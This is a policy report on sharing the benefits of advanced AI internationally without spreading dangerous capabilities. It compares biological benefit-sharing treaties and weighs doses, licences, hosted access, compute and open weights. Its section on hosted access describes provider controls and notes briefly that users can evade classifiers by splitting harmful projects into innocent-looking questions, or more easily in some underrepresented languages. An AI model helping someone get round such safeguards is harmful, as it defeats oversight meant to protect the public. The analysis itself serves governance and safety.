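# Sharing the benefits of advanced AI without spreading dangerous capabilities

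## What sharing the benefits of AI means, and why biological agreements are used as evidence

Benefit sharing is the deliberate effort to bring the gains from a technology or resource to people who would otherwise get little of them. Those gains may be cash, medicines, services, training or the technology itself. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use the term for sharing between countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines it as efforts to help people across the world get the economic and social gains from AI, and get them sooner. Because the effort must be deliberate, subsidising a chatbot for Kenyan clinics counts as benefit sharing, but offering the same chatbot in Kenya to win customers is ordinary trade.

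*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares an invention that was kept secret with one that was shared. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies elsewhere died in births that forceps could have eased. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company filed an open patent so that other manufacturers could use the design without paying royalties. By current estimates, the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

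Volvo could give its design to everyone because a seat belt is of no use to an attacker. Some AI systems, however, have dangerous capabilities, meaning that they can give substantial help towards large-scale harm, such as a major cyberattack or a biological weapon. These capabilities often come from the same skills as the benefits. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that existing systems could already advance drug discovery and also invent, or reinvent, dangerous chemicals. A model that predicts how a molecule will act on the body helps chemists find medicines, partly by ruling out candidates that would poison the patient. Someone who keeps the poisonous candidates instead can use the same model to design toxins.

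Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to build systems with dangerous capabilities, modify them or run them without limits. Benefit sharing can cause diffusion but doesn't have to. A hospital can receive a medicine designed with AI without gaining the ability to design one, whereas a laboratory that receives the model itself gains that ability too, and the developer may have no way of taking the model back. Dennis and colleagues argue that wider access increases risk in two ways. More people can misuse the systems, and more developers compete at the frontier, where each may cut safety testing to keep up. They add that misuse would cross borders and could do more damage in low- and middle-income countries, which have fewer resources to respond. The countries that stand to gain from sharing therefore have their own reasons to care whether dangerous capabilities spread with the benefits.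 *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) includes this concern in its definition of benefit sharing. It calls for fair distribution "under conditions of safety" and lists three pillars, which are the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities, the redistribution of economic gains, and technology transfer with capacity-building.

### Who asks for sharing, and why

Governments now often discuss sharing the benefits of AI. Bangladesh's foreign minister said that 128 delegations spoke about AI at the United Nations meetings of September 2026, up from five in 2022 (Reuters, in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). In July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that without international cooperation AI could widen global inequality (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). Companies use similar language.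 OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle. Trump administration officials have also argued for spreading American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. These parties do not all want the same thing, and Dennis and colleagues sort their reasons into three motives.

One motive for sharing AI's benefits is economic growth and development. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and the world is on track to meet only 17% of the targets behind the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. AI could raise productivity and improve health care, schooling and farming, but the gains may go first to rich countries and to the owners of capital. Automation could also erode the cheap-labour advantage that many poorer countries rely on. How much is at stake remains very uncertain, and a benefit-sharing agreement would look very different depending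 on the forecast used. The Reuters story cites the World Bank's view that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills, and an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years, or roughly 0.4% a year.

The second motive is technological self-determination, meaning a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and values, without undue outside control. A handful of countries build the leading AI systems, and other countries may come to depend on them. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel warned that poorer nations risk being unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they rely on (The Next Web, 2026). In September, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo,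 told the UN Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users".

The third motive is geopolitical. States that lead in AI may share its benefits to win allies and markets, or to obtain cooperation on safety. Dennis and colleagues describe a possible bargain in which a country gets access to AI if it accepts common safety standards, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme offered peaceful nuclear technology alongside limits on its military use. Sharing might also ease a race between developers by leaving the losers better off. It could equally intensify the race, because in some models of competition, transferring technology to a lagging state brings it close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile. States may also share to protect themselves, since AI tools that detect outbreaks or block cyberattacks in one country help protect its neighbours.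 Both leading powers have made gestures towards sharing. China names "shared benefits" as a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative, and in 2024 the United States launched a partnership that pledged $100 million for AI access and training in developing countries.

The motives can conflict within a single arrangement. Suppose a country runs its tax office and clinics on a foreign company's model. Services improve, which satisfies the growth motive. But the supplier can now threaten to cut the country off, as advocates of self-determination fear. Clare, Manning and Dennis observe in their summary of the Centre's report that a leading state with geopolitical aims may see this dependence as an advantage. Anyone drafting an agreement has to know each party's motives, because parties with different motives will judge its success differently.

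Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue for sharing on moral rather than strategic grounds. They argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing directly to it. They support this claim with five arguments, based on human rights, beneficence, the luck of birthplace, the shared history of human knowledge and global economic injustice. They concede that no single argument settles the matter. The human rights argument, for example, is strong while people lack food, shelter or medicine but weakens once they have them. The claim also does not include a right to a say in how the technology is governed, which is part of what Wagner was asking for.

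### Whether markets will spread the benefits anyway

One objection is that none of this requires an agreement, because software is easier to distribute than machinery and companies want customers everywhere. Dennis and colleagues list this first among the challenges to benefit sharing, saying that sharing "may be redundant". When they wrote, in early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded openly available language models hundreds of millions of times, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most of the world. Prices were falling but still high for people in poorer countries. A moderate month's use of one advanced model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, through its programming interface cost about $18, which was a small part of an average American's monthly income but about 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia.

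Markets are most likely to solve the problem of price, but other barriers look harder to remove. Two billion people have no internet connection. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a November 2026 notice about the scientific panel's latest work, reports large gaps in how well AI systems perform in many underrepresented languages, and adds that users can get round safety protections more easily in some of them. Applications built for particular tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits where they were adapted to local conditions. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in a United Nations release on the panel's first report that the benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist".

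The sceptic's best evidence also supports the opposite view. When anyone can download a model, any dangerous capabilities spread along with its benefits, and no agreement has set conditions. Markets also provide only what companies are willing to sell and governments allow them to sell. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and Dennis and colleagues expect disputes over sharing to be sharpest when AI matters most to national strategy. The claim that sharing agreements are redundant is therefore fairly convincing for cheap, general-purpose assistants in places with electricity and internet access. It is weak for people who lack these, and weaker still for systems that their makers withhold as dangerous.

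### Access and benefit sharing in biology

No one has yet run a comprehensive scheme for sharing the benefits of AI, but biology has a record of benefit-sharing agreements to study. Under a legal principle called access and benefit sharing (ABS), whoever uses a country's genetic resources needs that country's permission and owes it a share of the gains. A genetic resource is material from a plant, animal or microbe that contains genes and has actual or potential value.

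Suppose a drug company wants to study a soil bacterium from another country. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing* (2010), a country that requires consent must explain how to apply for it and issue a permit when it agrees. The two sides then agree on written terms, which may cover benefit-sharing, intellectual property, passing the material to others and settling disputes. If the research leads to a product, the company owes the benefits set out in the terms, such as money, training or joint research. This kind of contract for a biological sample is called a material transfer agreement.

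Governments have built several agreements on this principle or close to it:

- 1992: The Convention on Biological Diversity opened for signature at the Rio "Earth Summit". It came into force in December 1993, with fair sharing of the benefits from genetic resources as one of its three objectives.
- 2001: Countries adopted the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, or plant treaty. It created a common pool of crop seeds, which breeders can draw on under one standard contract instead of bargaining with each country.
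- 2010: After six years of negotiation, the convention's members adopted the Nagoya Protocol, with its rules on consent and agreed terms.
- 2011: Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) unanimously adopted an influenza framework, which WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework* page dates to 24 May. It covers influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, leaves out seasonal influenza and is not a binding treaty. WHO states its aim as sharing viruses and sharing benefits "on an equal footing".
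- February 2025: The convention's members launched the Cali Fund for payments from companies that use sequence data, the genetic code of organisms stored as digital information. The United Nations (2025) announced that at least half the money would go to indigenous peoples and local communities.
- May 2025: The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. Its members left the system for sharing pathogens and benefits to a later annex. The agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts that annex, as PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) explains, and in November 2026 negotiators were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

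The Cali Fund invites large companies in AI and other industries to contribute 1% of global profit or 0.1% of global revenue, according to Covington's *The Cali Fund and Why Legal Certainty Matters for Life Sciences R&D* (2025), a law firm's guide. The payments are voluntary, and the first was $1,000, as Eco-Business reported in *'Cali Fund' aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*.

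### How far the comparison holds

These agreements are useful evidence because they are long-running attempts to make the users of a valuable technology pay or supply those without it. Companies with laboratories and factories turn genetic material into drugs, seeds and vaccines that many countries cannot make for themselves. For more than thirty years, governments have tried to impose duties on these companies through separate bargains, common funds, and contracts signed before an emergency. The agreements run into difficulty when researchers post genetic sequences in open databases, because companies can then use the sequences without asking for the samples, and countries lose the chance to set terms. AI presents the same difficulty because open weights, the learned parameters of a model released for anyone to download, are just as easy to copy.

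*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on AI governance institutions, describes the Nagoya Protocol as a deal in which poorer countries receive benefits in exchange for their genetic resources. The paper also lists AI misuse alongside biosafety failures as a danger that can start in a poorer country and reach rich ones.

The largest difference is that the biological agreements were exchanges, in which the countries supplying samples had something the users needed. Before the influenza framework existed, Indonesia withheld samples of influenza virus, arguing that access to the vaccines and antivirals others developed from such samples should be fairer. *WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* recounts that health officials feared for the world's ability to track a pandemic. The negotiations produced a framework that addressed both sides' demands.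 Most countries without advanced AI have nothing equivalent to withhold. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could restrict the supply of AI chips, but they are not the countries advocates mainly want to help. The others can offer markets, data, diplomatic support and cooperation on safety standards. These have value, but a developer can usually carry on without any one country's contribution.

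Where companies avoided their duties under a biological agreement even though suppliers could withhold samples, there is little reason to expect an AI agreement with weaker suppliers to do better, unless its terms are stronger. The biological agreements that worked may have done so because suppliers had bargaining power that the would-be beneficiaries of AI lack.

The other difference is that negotiators mostly did not design these agreements to hold back a dangerous capability. They usually worried that material would move too slowly or that sharing it would not bring the promised benefits. The Nagoya Protocol, for instance, asks governments to pay due regard to health emergencies and lets them consider faster access to genetic resources in such cases. In February 2026, critics of the draft annex to the Pandemic Agreement complained that it put too much weight on speed and too little on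 safety, accountability and fairness (Down To Earth, *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact*, 2026). The biological agreements can therefore provide evidence on whether promised benefits arrive, but much less on how to share a technology while withholding part of it. For that, writers on AI more often look to nuclear arrangements, such as the international fuel bank that Ho and colleagues mention.

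Using these agreements as evidence does not mean recommending them. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*, a legal critique, argues that access and benefit-sharing (ABS) is fundamentally flawed and cannot produce equity in health. That view and more hopeful ones can be tested by asking the same four questions about every agreement.

1. What did the users deliver? A promise, a signed contract and a crate of vaccines are different things, and official reports sometimes count all of them as benefits.
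2. To whom did they deliver it? Money paid to a government or an international fund may or may not reach a farmer or a patient.
3. What was it worth? A payment can look large beside a ministry's budget and trivial beside the sales of the companies that made it, and a vaccine loses much of its value if it arrives after the outbreak.
4. Who complied? Rich countries' record on general aid gives reason to ask: in 2023 only five of 31 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development exceeded the UN's target of 0.7% of national income.

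## Sorting benefits by how much capability they carry

The parties to an AI agreement first have to decide what to share. A negotiator who treats cash, medicines, chatbot accounts and copies of a model the same way may refuse to share something harmless or hand over more capability than intended.

Few people except pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using a drug-discovery system themselves. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) therefore suggests that a few designated users could run such a system in a controlled setting, while the resulting medicines go to anyone who needs them.

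Suppose a company uses an AI model to design a vaccine against a virus spreading in several countries, none of which could have designed one. The company could send doses, license a local factory to make the vaccine, let local scientists use the model over the internet, or give them a copy of the model. All of these share benefits, but they pass on very different amounts of capability. The table below covers a wider range of benefits, ordered roughly from least capability to most.

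| Benefit | What the recipient can newly do | Whether the supplier can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Buy whatever is for sale, possibly including items lower in this table | Only by stopping future payments |
| Finished products and results, such as medicines, forecasts and security fixes | Treat patients, plan for a storm, repair software | No, but there is little to take back |
| Narrow tools, such as a program that recognises crop diseases in photographs | Repeat one kind of task | Only if the tool runs on the supplier's computers |
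| Hosted access: use of a general model that stays on its provider's computers | Get help with any task the provider allows | Yes, apart from answers already given |
| The right to fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on one's own examples | Change the model's behaviour, and perhaps weaken its safeguards | Yes, while the altered model stays with the provider |
| Computing power | Run or train models of one's own choosing | Yes if rented, hardly ever if the chips have been delivered |
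| Open weights | Run, copy and alter a model without supervision | No |
| Training methods and expertise | Build new systems, given enough chips and data | No |

### Four tests for placing an item

Reversibility matters most when nobody yet knows how dangerous an item is. If a hosted model turns out to help with weapons, its provider can block the requests or close the account, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A test of reversibility has to cover everything the recipient keeps after access ends. A country that rents computing power for a year and trains a model on it still has the model when the rental ends. A customer of a hosted model can save its answers and use them to train another model, which is called distillation.

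The official terms of a transfer are a poor guide to whether it can be reversed. Seger and colleagues describe how Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to academics and others whom it approved case by case. A week later the weights had leaked, and anyone could download them. In another case, Google researchers published a technique for imitating artistic styles but withheld the code, fearing misuse. Within 11 days one person had reproduced the technique from the published description, and then released it publicly.

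The more general a system is, the harder it is to judge whether sharing it is safe. Before sharing a general model, a supplier has to consider every kind of harm it might assist, whereas a program that recognises crop diseases would be of little use to an attacker. Narrow tools can still be dangerous, such as the drug-discovery system, whose one skill would be useful to a poisoner.

Another test is whether the item helps someone build or modify a frontier system, one of the most advanced AI systems. Developers need chips, data, skilled people and knowledge of training procedures. Dennis and colleagues point out that having plenty of one may be of little use without the others. They raise this as a problem for development, but it also affects risk. A thousand chips would add far more capability to a country whose AI programme lacks only chips than to one without engineers, so the supplier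 has to consider what the recipient already has. Skilled people are harder to classify because they move between countries. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there, so a training programme in one country may add to the capability of another.

The remaining test is how much harm the worst recipient could do. The worst recipient of vaccine doses is usually someone other than the minister who signs the agreement, and may be an official who sells them privately. With a hosted model, it is the customer who best hides the purpose of their questions. With open weights, it could be anyone in the world who can run the model, including governments the supplier would never have dealt with. The supplier must also consider who may govern the recipient country in ten years.

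Harm matters more than the other three results, so adding up all four would be a mistake. A developer can release the weights of a small translation model, even though the release is permanent, because the worst recipient could do little damage with it. But if the worst recipient could start an epidemic, even a reversible transfer may be too risky, because closing an account does not erase what its user has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open weights, similarly proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. Developers could then share more capable models under the right conditions and withhold others where the threat of misuse is credible.

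### The vaccine in four forms

Doses help soonest. If the company keeps its promise, people at risk benefit as soon as it has made and shipped enough. Doses also spread almost no capability, because a good laboratory could work out what a dose contains but would learn little about how to design the next vaccine. The country therefore has to ask for help again when another virus appears.

A manufacturing licence takes longer to help, perhaps months where a suitable factory exists and years where someone has to build one. The country then has its own supply, and its neighbours have a second source. The licence also spreads skill in making biological products, which carries some danger because some of the same equipment and knowledge can be used to grow harmful organisms. It adds nothing to anyone's AI capability. How much the licence helps depends on its terms. Dennis and colleagues note that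 many technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme for cutting emissions in poorer countries, came with restrictive intellectual property clauses that made it hard for recipients to adapt green technology to local conditions. A vaccine licence would have the same fault if it forbade the factory to adjust the vaccine for a local strain.

Hosted use of the design tool benefits scientists first, and only a few in the country may be able to use it. They could start at once, perhaps on a disease that the company ignores because its victims are poor. Patients would probably wait years for the resulting vaccine to go through laboratory work, trials and manufacture. Hosted use spreads the ability to design vaccines, along with some ability to design more harmful things. How much of that harmful ability spreads depends on how well the provider checks its users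 and their requests.

If the company hands over the model itself, the same scientists can retrain it on local strains, keep their data at home and carry on working if the company closes or its government imposes sanctions. Patients wait about as long as they would with the hosted tool. But the full capability now spreads, including to anyone who copies the files, and users can remove the safeguards. If the company designed the vaccine with a general model, any ability that model has to attack computer networks spreads too.

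*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an intermediate arrangement for a group of allied states. The developer transfers its model to one licensed organisation in a member state, and that organisation offers hosted access to local users. Someone would have to monitor for copying of the model and for fine-tuning that produces dangerous capabilities, much as inspectors check that nuclear power plants do not divert their fuel.

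The safest option is therefore also the fastest way to help people at risk in the present outbreak. The riskier options mainly help with later outbreaks, when the country might otherwise have to wait for a foreign company's decision. An agreement could combine doses this year, a licence for the local factory and hosted use of the tool for a laboratory that passes a security check.

### Where the order is uncertain

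Money comes first in the table because it contains no technology, but a recipient can spend it on technology. Dennis and colleagues consider this flexibility the chief advantage of financial transfers, which can pay for AI resources, access to AI systems or something unrelated. A large payment to a government might fund a data centre, though small payments to households will not. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $78 million, and a forecast that computing power for a single training run could cost up to $1 billion by 2027. Reserving the money for clinics would help less than it seems to, because the government could then move its existing clinic budget to chips. The risk from money depends largely on whether anyone will sell chips to the recipient government.

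Computing power is also difficult to place, in this case because the capability it carries depends on how it is shared. Cloud credits that let a university run an approved model are much like hosted access, but a shipment of advanced chips is nearly permanent, and the new owner can train whatever it likes on them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that giving poorer countries more computing power could be an important way to reduce global inequality. It also notes a concern that international coordination on responsible use may become harder once many states have large amounts. Coordination could become harder even if none of those states meant any harm.

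"Expertise" covers an even wider range. A course that teaches nurses to check an AI system's advice passes on almost no dangerous capability, while a two-year placement with a team training frontier models passes on a great deal. In agreements, "capacity-building" may refer to either.

Finished results can also help attackers. When a software company publishes a security fix, attackers can compare the old version with the new one, find the flaw and attack computers that have not yet installed the fix. Countries that update slowly may then be in more danger than before. A scheme for sharing security fixes has to help these countries install the fixes, not just announce them.

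### How two frameworks list the options

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, divide benefit sharing into three approaches, which follow the stages of making and selling AI:

- Sharing resources could mean pooling computing power between countries, as physicists pool equipment at CERN, or subsidising cloud services. It could also mean training engineers, publishing datasets or explaining how developers trained a model. Data trusts would license data to developers and collect a share of the revenue.
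- Sharing access could mean cheaper models, open weights, government subsidies or lower prices in poorer countries. Funders could also offer prizes for applications in health, farming and education, or promise in advance to buy them.
- Sharing proceeds could mean that companies give away part of any exceptional profits, or that governments tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid. A global fund could make grants, or a public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad.

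These categories show who would have to act, but they are little help in judging danger. "Access" includes both a chatbot account and a permanent copy of a model, and "resources" includes both a collection of Swahili texts and the training procedure for a frontier system. Vaccine doses don't clearly fit any of the three. The Centre's report treats danger separately, as a challenge that can arise under every approach. It recommends starting immediately with digital infrastructure and applications for development, which it considers promising and low-risk.

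The Oxford framework of December 2025, by Adan and colleagues, divides the subject differently, into three pillars. One, redistribution of economic gains, corresponds closely to what the Centre calls proceeds. Another, technology transfer and capacity-building, covers much of what the Centre calls resources and access. The third, non-proliferation, has no counterpart among the Centre's approaches because it limits what can be shared. The Oxford definition requires sharing to take place under conditions of safety, so a transfer that spreads a dangerous capability would not count as benefit sharing. A drafter who adopts this definition has to show that each item is safe enough before including it.

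The pillars can still conflict in practice. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) lists mechanisms from a workshop held before India's AI summit of February 2026. One is a public AI infrastructure, modelled on India's digital payment system, that would offer datasets, efficient models and computing credits and would train government teams. Others are patent pools, which helped bring life-saving medicines to more people, and coalitions of countries with a shared need, such as skills or computing power. The Initiative also wanted the summit's declaration to commit its signatories to open-weight models and responsible licensing. Small models that suit local languages probably pose little danger. But a commitment to "open-weight models" with no limit on capability would also cover much stronger ones, and a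 licence would not stop people who ignore its terms.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) leaves a similar gap. It calls for "controlled" flows of computing power, algorithms, data and applications across borders. These items carry very different risks, so an agreement would have to spell out the controls for each.

### Whether sharing only products and money keeps countries dependent

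The four tests favour medicine and cash over AI models. The strongest objection is that this leaves recipients dependent on the supplier and without a say in what the supplier does. Many governments want technological self-determination, which neither medicine nor cash provides. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), who both also worked on the Oxford framework, warn that "sharing" may mirror dependency and that talk of "benefits" seems to deny the extractive roots of the profits. They expect benefit sharing on its present course to reinforce the power of the United States and China, and say that earlier arrangements in health and space rarely corrected such imbalances.

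Saffron Huang and Sam Manning apply a related argument to money in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*. They criticize the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies promise to donate part of their profits if these ever become enormous. They argue that by the time a company owed large payments, it might have enough influence to overturn, evade or ignore the promise, and workers displaced by automation would have lost much of their bargaining power. Huang and Manning would prefer to spread opportunities earlier, through shared computing power, training, digital infrastructure and wider ownership of AI companies, though they accept that redistribution may also be necessary.

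In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the general aim by backing the New Delhi Declaration. The National (2026) describes the declaration's premise as the idea that AI must be shared equitably and not concentrated in the hands of a few. Signing it did not require any country to give up models or voting power.

The objection is partly a demand for power. Sharing benefits leaves the balance of power between supplier and recipient roughly unchanged, whereas sharing power gives the recipient a capability or a right to make decisions that it can use even when the supplier disagrees. Vaccine doses are a benefit, the model is a form of power, and a manufacturing licence is somewhere in between. The boundary is not sharp, since a very large income that the supplier cannot cut off would also give the recipient power.

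A country can gain some kinds of power without gaining dangerous capabilities. Seger and colleagues distinguish sharing control over AI governance from sharing the use of AI, its development and its profits. GovAI's *Voice and Access in AI* considers both a voice in governance and access to capabilities. A recipient country could help choose the safety tests that a model must pass, vote on who receives scarce vaccine doses or hold voting shares in a developer, without having the model's weights. If a country objects to having no say, these rights would address that better than another shipment would. They may also be harder to obtain, because the supplier has to give up some control.

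Giving a country more capability does not necessarily end its dependence either. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a policy paper addressed to the G7 governments, recommends binding access rights, continuity clauses and jointly governed infrastructure to guard against providers withdrawing access. Without such protection, a country that builds its health service around a hosted model could be more vulnerable to being cut off than one that receives medicines from several suppliers. Dennis and colleagues similarly argue that a country that has planned around any promised benefit may be worse off when it stops. Open weights remove the threat of losing access to a model, but the country still needs chips to run it and may depend on foreign developers for its successor.

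Local expertise and infrastructure can also reduce dependence, and much of what countries need carries little danger. Only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and a separate study cited by Dennis and colleagues found that 47% of the region's urban residents had access, compared with 12% of its rural residents. Electricity, internet connections and affordable devices would make almost every form of benefit sharing more useful. So would engineers who can adapt software for local clinics, officials who can test a foreign system before buying it, and datasets in neglected languages. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has gathered data in dozens of these languages through its Aya project. In the vaccine example, cold storage, trial sites and a competent regulator would help the country use doses now and a manufacturing licence later, whichever company supplied them.

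This reply has limits. Ho and colleagues expect the cost of overcoming such obstacles to be substantial, and doubt whether an international AI organisation would be an effective way to do it. Local skills could also lose some of their value. The Windfall Trust, which works on sharing AI's wealth, considers a future in which AI can do nearly all economically relevant work. The main problem would then be guaranteeing poorer countries access to the technology and a share of the wealth, rather than creating new tools for them. A country's own engineers would protect it less, and handing over the most capable models would be especially dangerous. The country's position would depend much more on whether it had secured enforceable rights to access, payment and a vote while it still had bargaining power.

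## Letting others use models and computing power without handing them over

A country that wants more than medicines or cash may only need a way for its hospitals, ministries and universities to query an AI model. Hosted access provides this without giving the country its own copy. Similarly, the country can rent computing power through the cloud instead of owning the chips. Both arrangements let the supplier keep controls that it would lose by handing over the model or the hardware.

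### How hosted access works

When an agriculture ministry asks a hosted model about a wheat disease, the question travels over the internet to the provider's data centre. Computers there run the model and send back an answer. The ministry receives text, while the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that produce the answer, stay where they are. The provider can therefore step in at several points:

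1. Before opening an account, it can ask who the customer is and check documents.
2. When a request arrives, separate programs called classifiers can look for signs of a prohibited purpose and block it.
3. Classifiers can also check the answer before the customer sees it.
4. The provider can set different limits for different customers, so that a hospital's security team gets help that it refuses to an anonymous user.
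5. It can keep requests and answers for a while and look for patterns that no single question would reveal.
6. It can narrow or close the account.

None of these controls is reliable alone. A classifier has to infer intentions from words, so someone may get past it by splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. Thieves can steal an approved customer's login. Record-keeping also burdens honest users, because a health ministry, for example, may have to let a foreign company store details about patients. Anthropic, the American developer of the Mythos models described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, requires records from those models to be kept for 30 days by default. It is preparing an alternative that keeps the records and runs automated monitoring on the customer's own infrastructure.

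### Renting chips and shipping them

Cloud computing works in a similar way. A research institute might rent a thousand chips for two weeks, send its program and data to the cloud company, and collect the results. The chips never leave the company's building. The company knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. This helps it tell whether a customer is training a frontier model, which occupies a very large number of chips for weeks or months, or running a small finished model, which takes only a few.

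The cloud company knows less about what its customers use the computing power for, because it does not normally read their code or data, and a hospital would object if it did. It can therefore notice a large training run more easily than a small dangerous one. A customer could also divide a large run between several companies, which would notice only if they compared records. Since a customer keeps the model it trained on rented chips after the rental ends, an agreement might let institutions run approved models freely but require permission for training above a set amount of computing power.

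Once a supplier has shipped chips, it can refuse replacements or newer generations, but it can't see what the chips are doing or switch them off unless the agreement provides for inspection. The recipient benefits because no foreign company can cut off its access overnight, its data stay in the country, and owning may cost less than renting if the chips are always in use. But a country with few engineers may leave expensive machines idle, and would do better to rent.

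A foreign cloud company could also build a data centre inside the recipient country and run it. Sensitive data would then stay in the country, and the company would still decide who used the chips. But the host government could seize the building, which it couldn't do to a data centre abroad.

### One model released as two products

Anthropic now uses hosted access to sell a single model under two sets of rules. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2 at the same price.

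Customers lose very little outside the restricted fields. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. Customers working in the restricted fields lose a lot. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its generally available models as conservative enough to block most cyber work. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when the company released Fable 5, an earlier version, it expected the filters to trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes teachers and accountants, who would almost never trigger a filter, and security engineers, who would trigger one all day.

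It is harder to judge from outside how well such filters hold up. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a scheme that gave selected defenders early use of Mythos. The company wrote there that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the highly robust safeguards needed. Fable 5 went on general release later the same month.

Anthropic has also begun to share the model's results without letting recipients talk to the model. The company reasons in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model. It therefore built Mythos into a scanning service that examines a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask for an attack program. The company also promised $35 million in credits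 to organisations that repair open-source software, which anyone may use and much of the world runs on. A ministry in Dhaka that uses such software benefits from a repair once it installs the update, without applying to anybody.

### Who can apply, and whether poorer countries can

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions for security work, which become stricter as the permitted work becomes more dangerous.

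| Level of access | What it allows | Who can apply, and with what | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Individuals with photo identification; organisations with a registration number and basic login security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Organisations with background checks, controlled devices and proof of a competent testing team | Two weeks, now longer because of demand |
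| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and payments between banks | Organisations that meet stricter security rules and can show authority for the tests; the US government takes part in the review | None |

The conditions name no eligible or excluded countries. An independent researcher in Lagos with a passport, a phone camera and a paid subscription can apply for Defense Access, and so can a national team that responds to cyberattacks. Red Team Access is harder to get. A company's in-house team may need an international security certificate or a paid flaw-reporting programme that has run for at least a year. Government teams face easier requirements and can submit public research or an edited test report instead of professional certificates. But they still need the background checks, controlled devices and login systems, which cost money and staff time.

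The best-documented recipients are in rich countries. In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5 (The News International, *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing*, 2026). In November, verified security teams in the American public sector gained access to Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners and added roughly 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Those countries could all be wealthy, so the figure is not evidence that poorer countries have taken part.

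The provider's own government can also decide who gets access. American export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 in 2026. In late June, Anthropic began restoring it to select organisations after the US government gave permission (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). The company's notice mentions only American organisations. A foreign hospital could meet every condition the company sets and still depend on the US government's decision.

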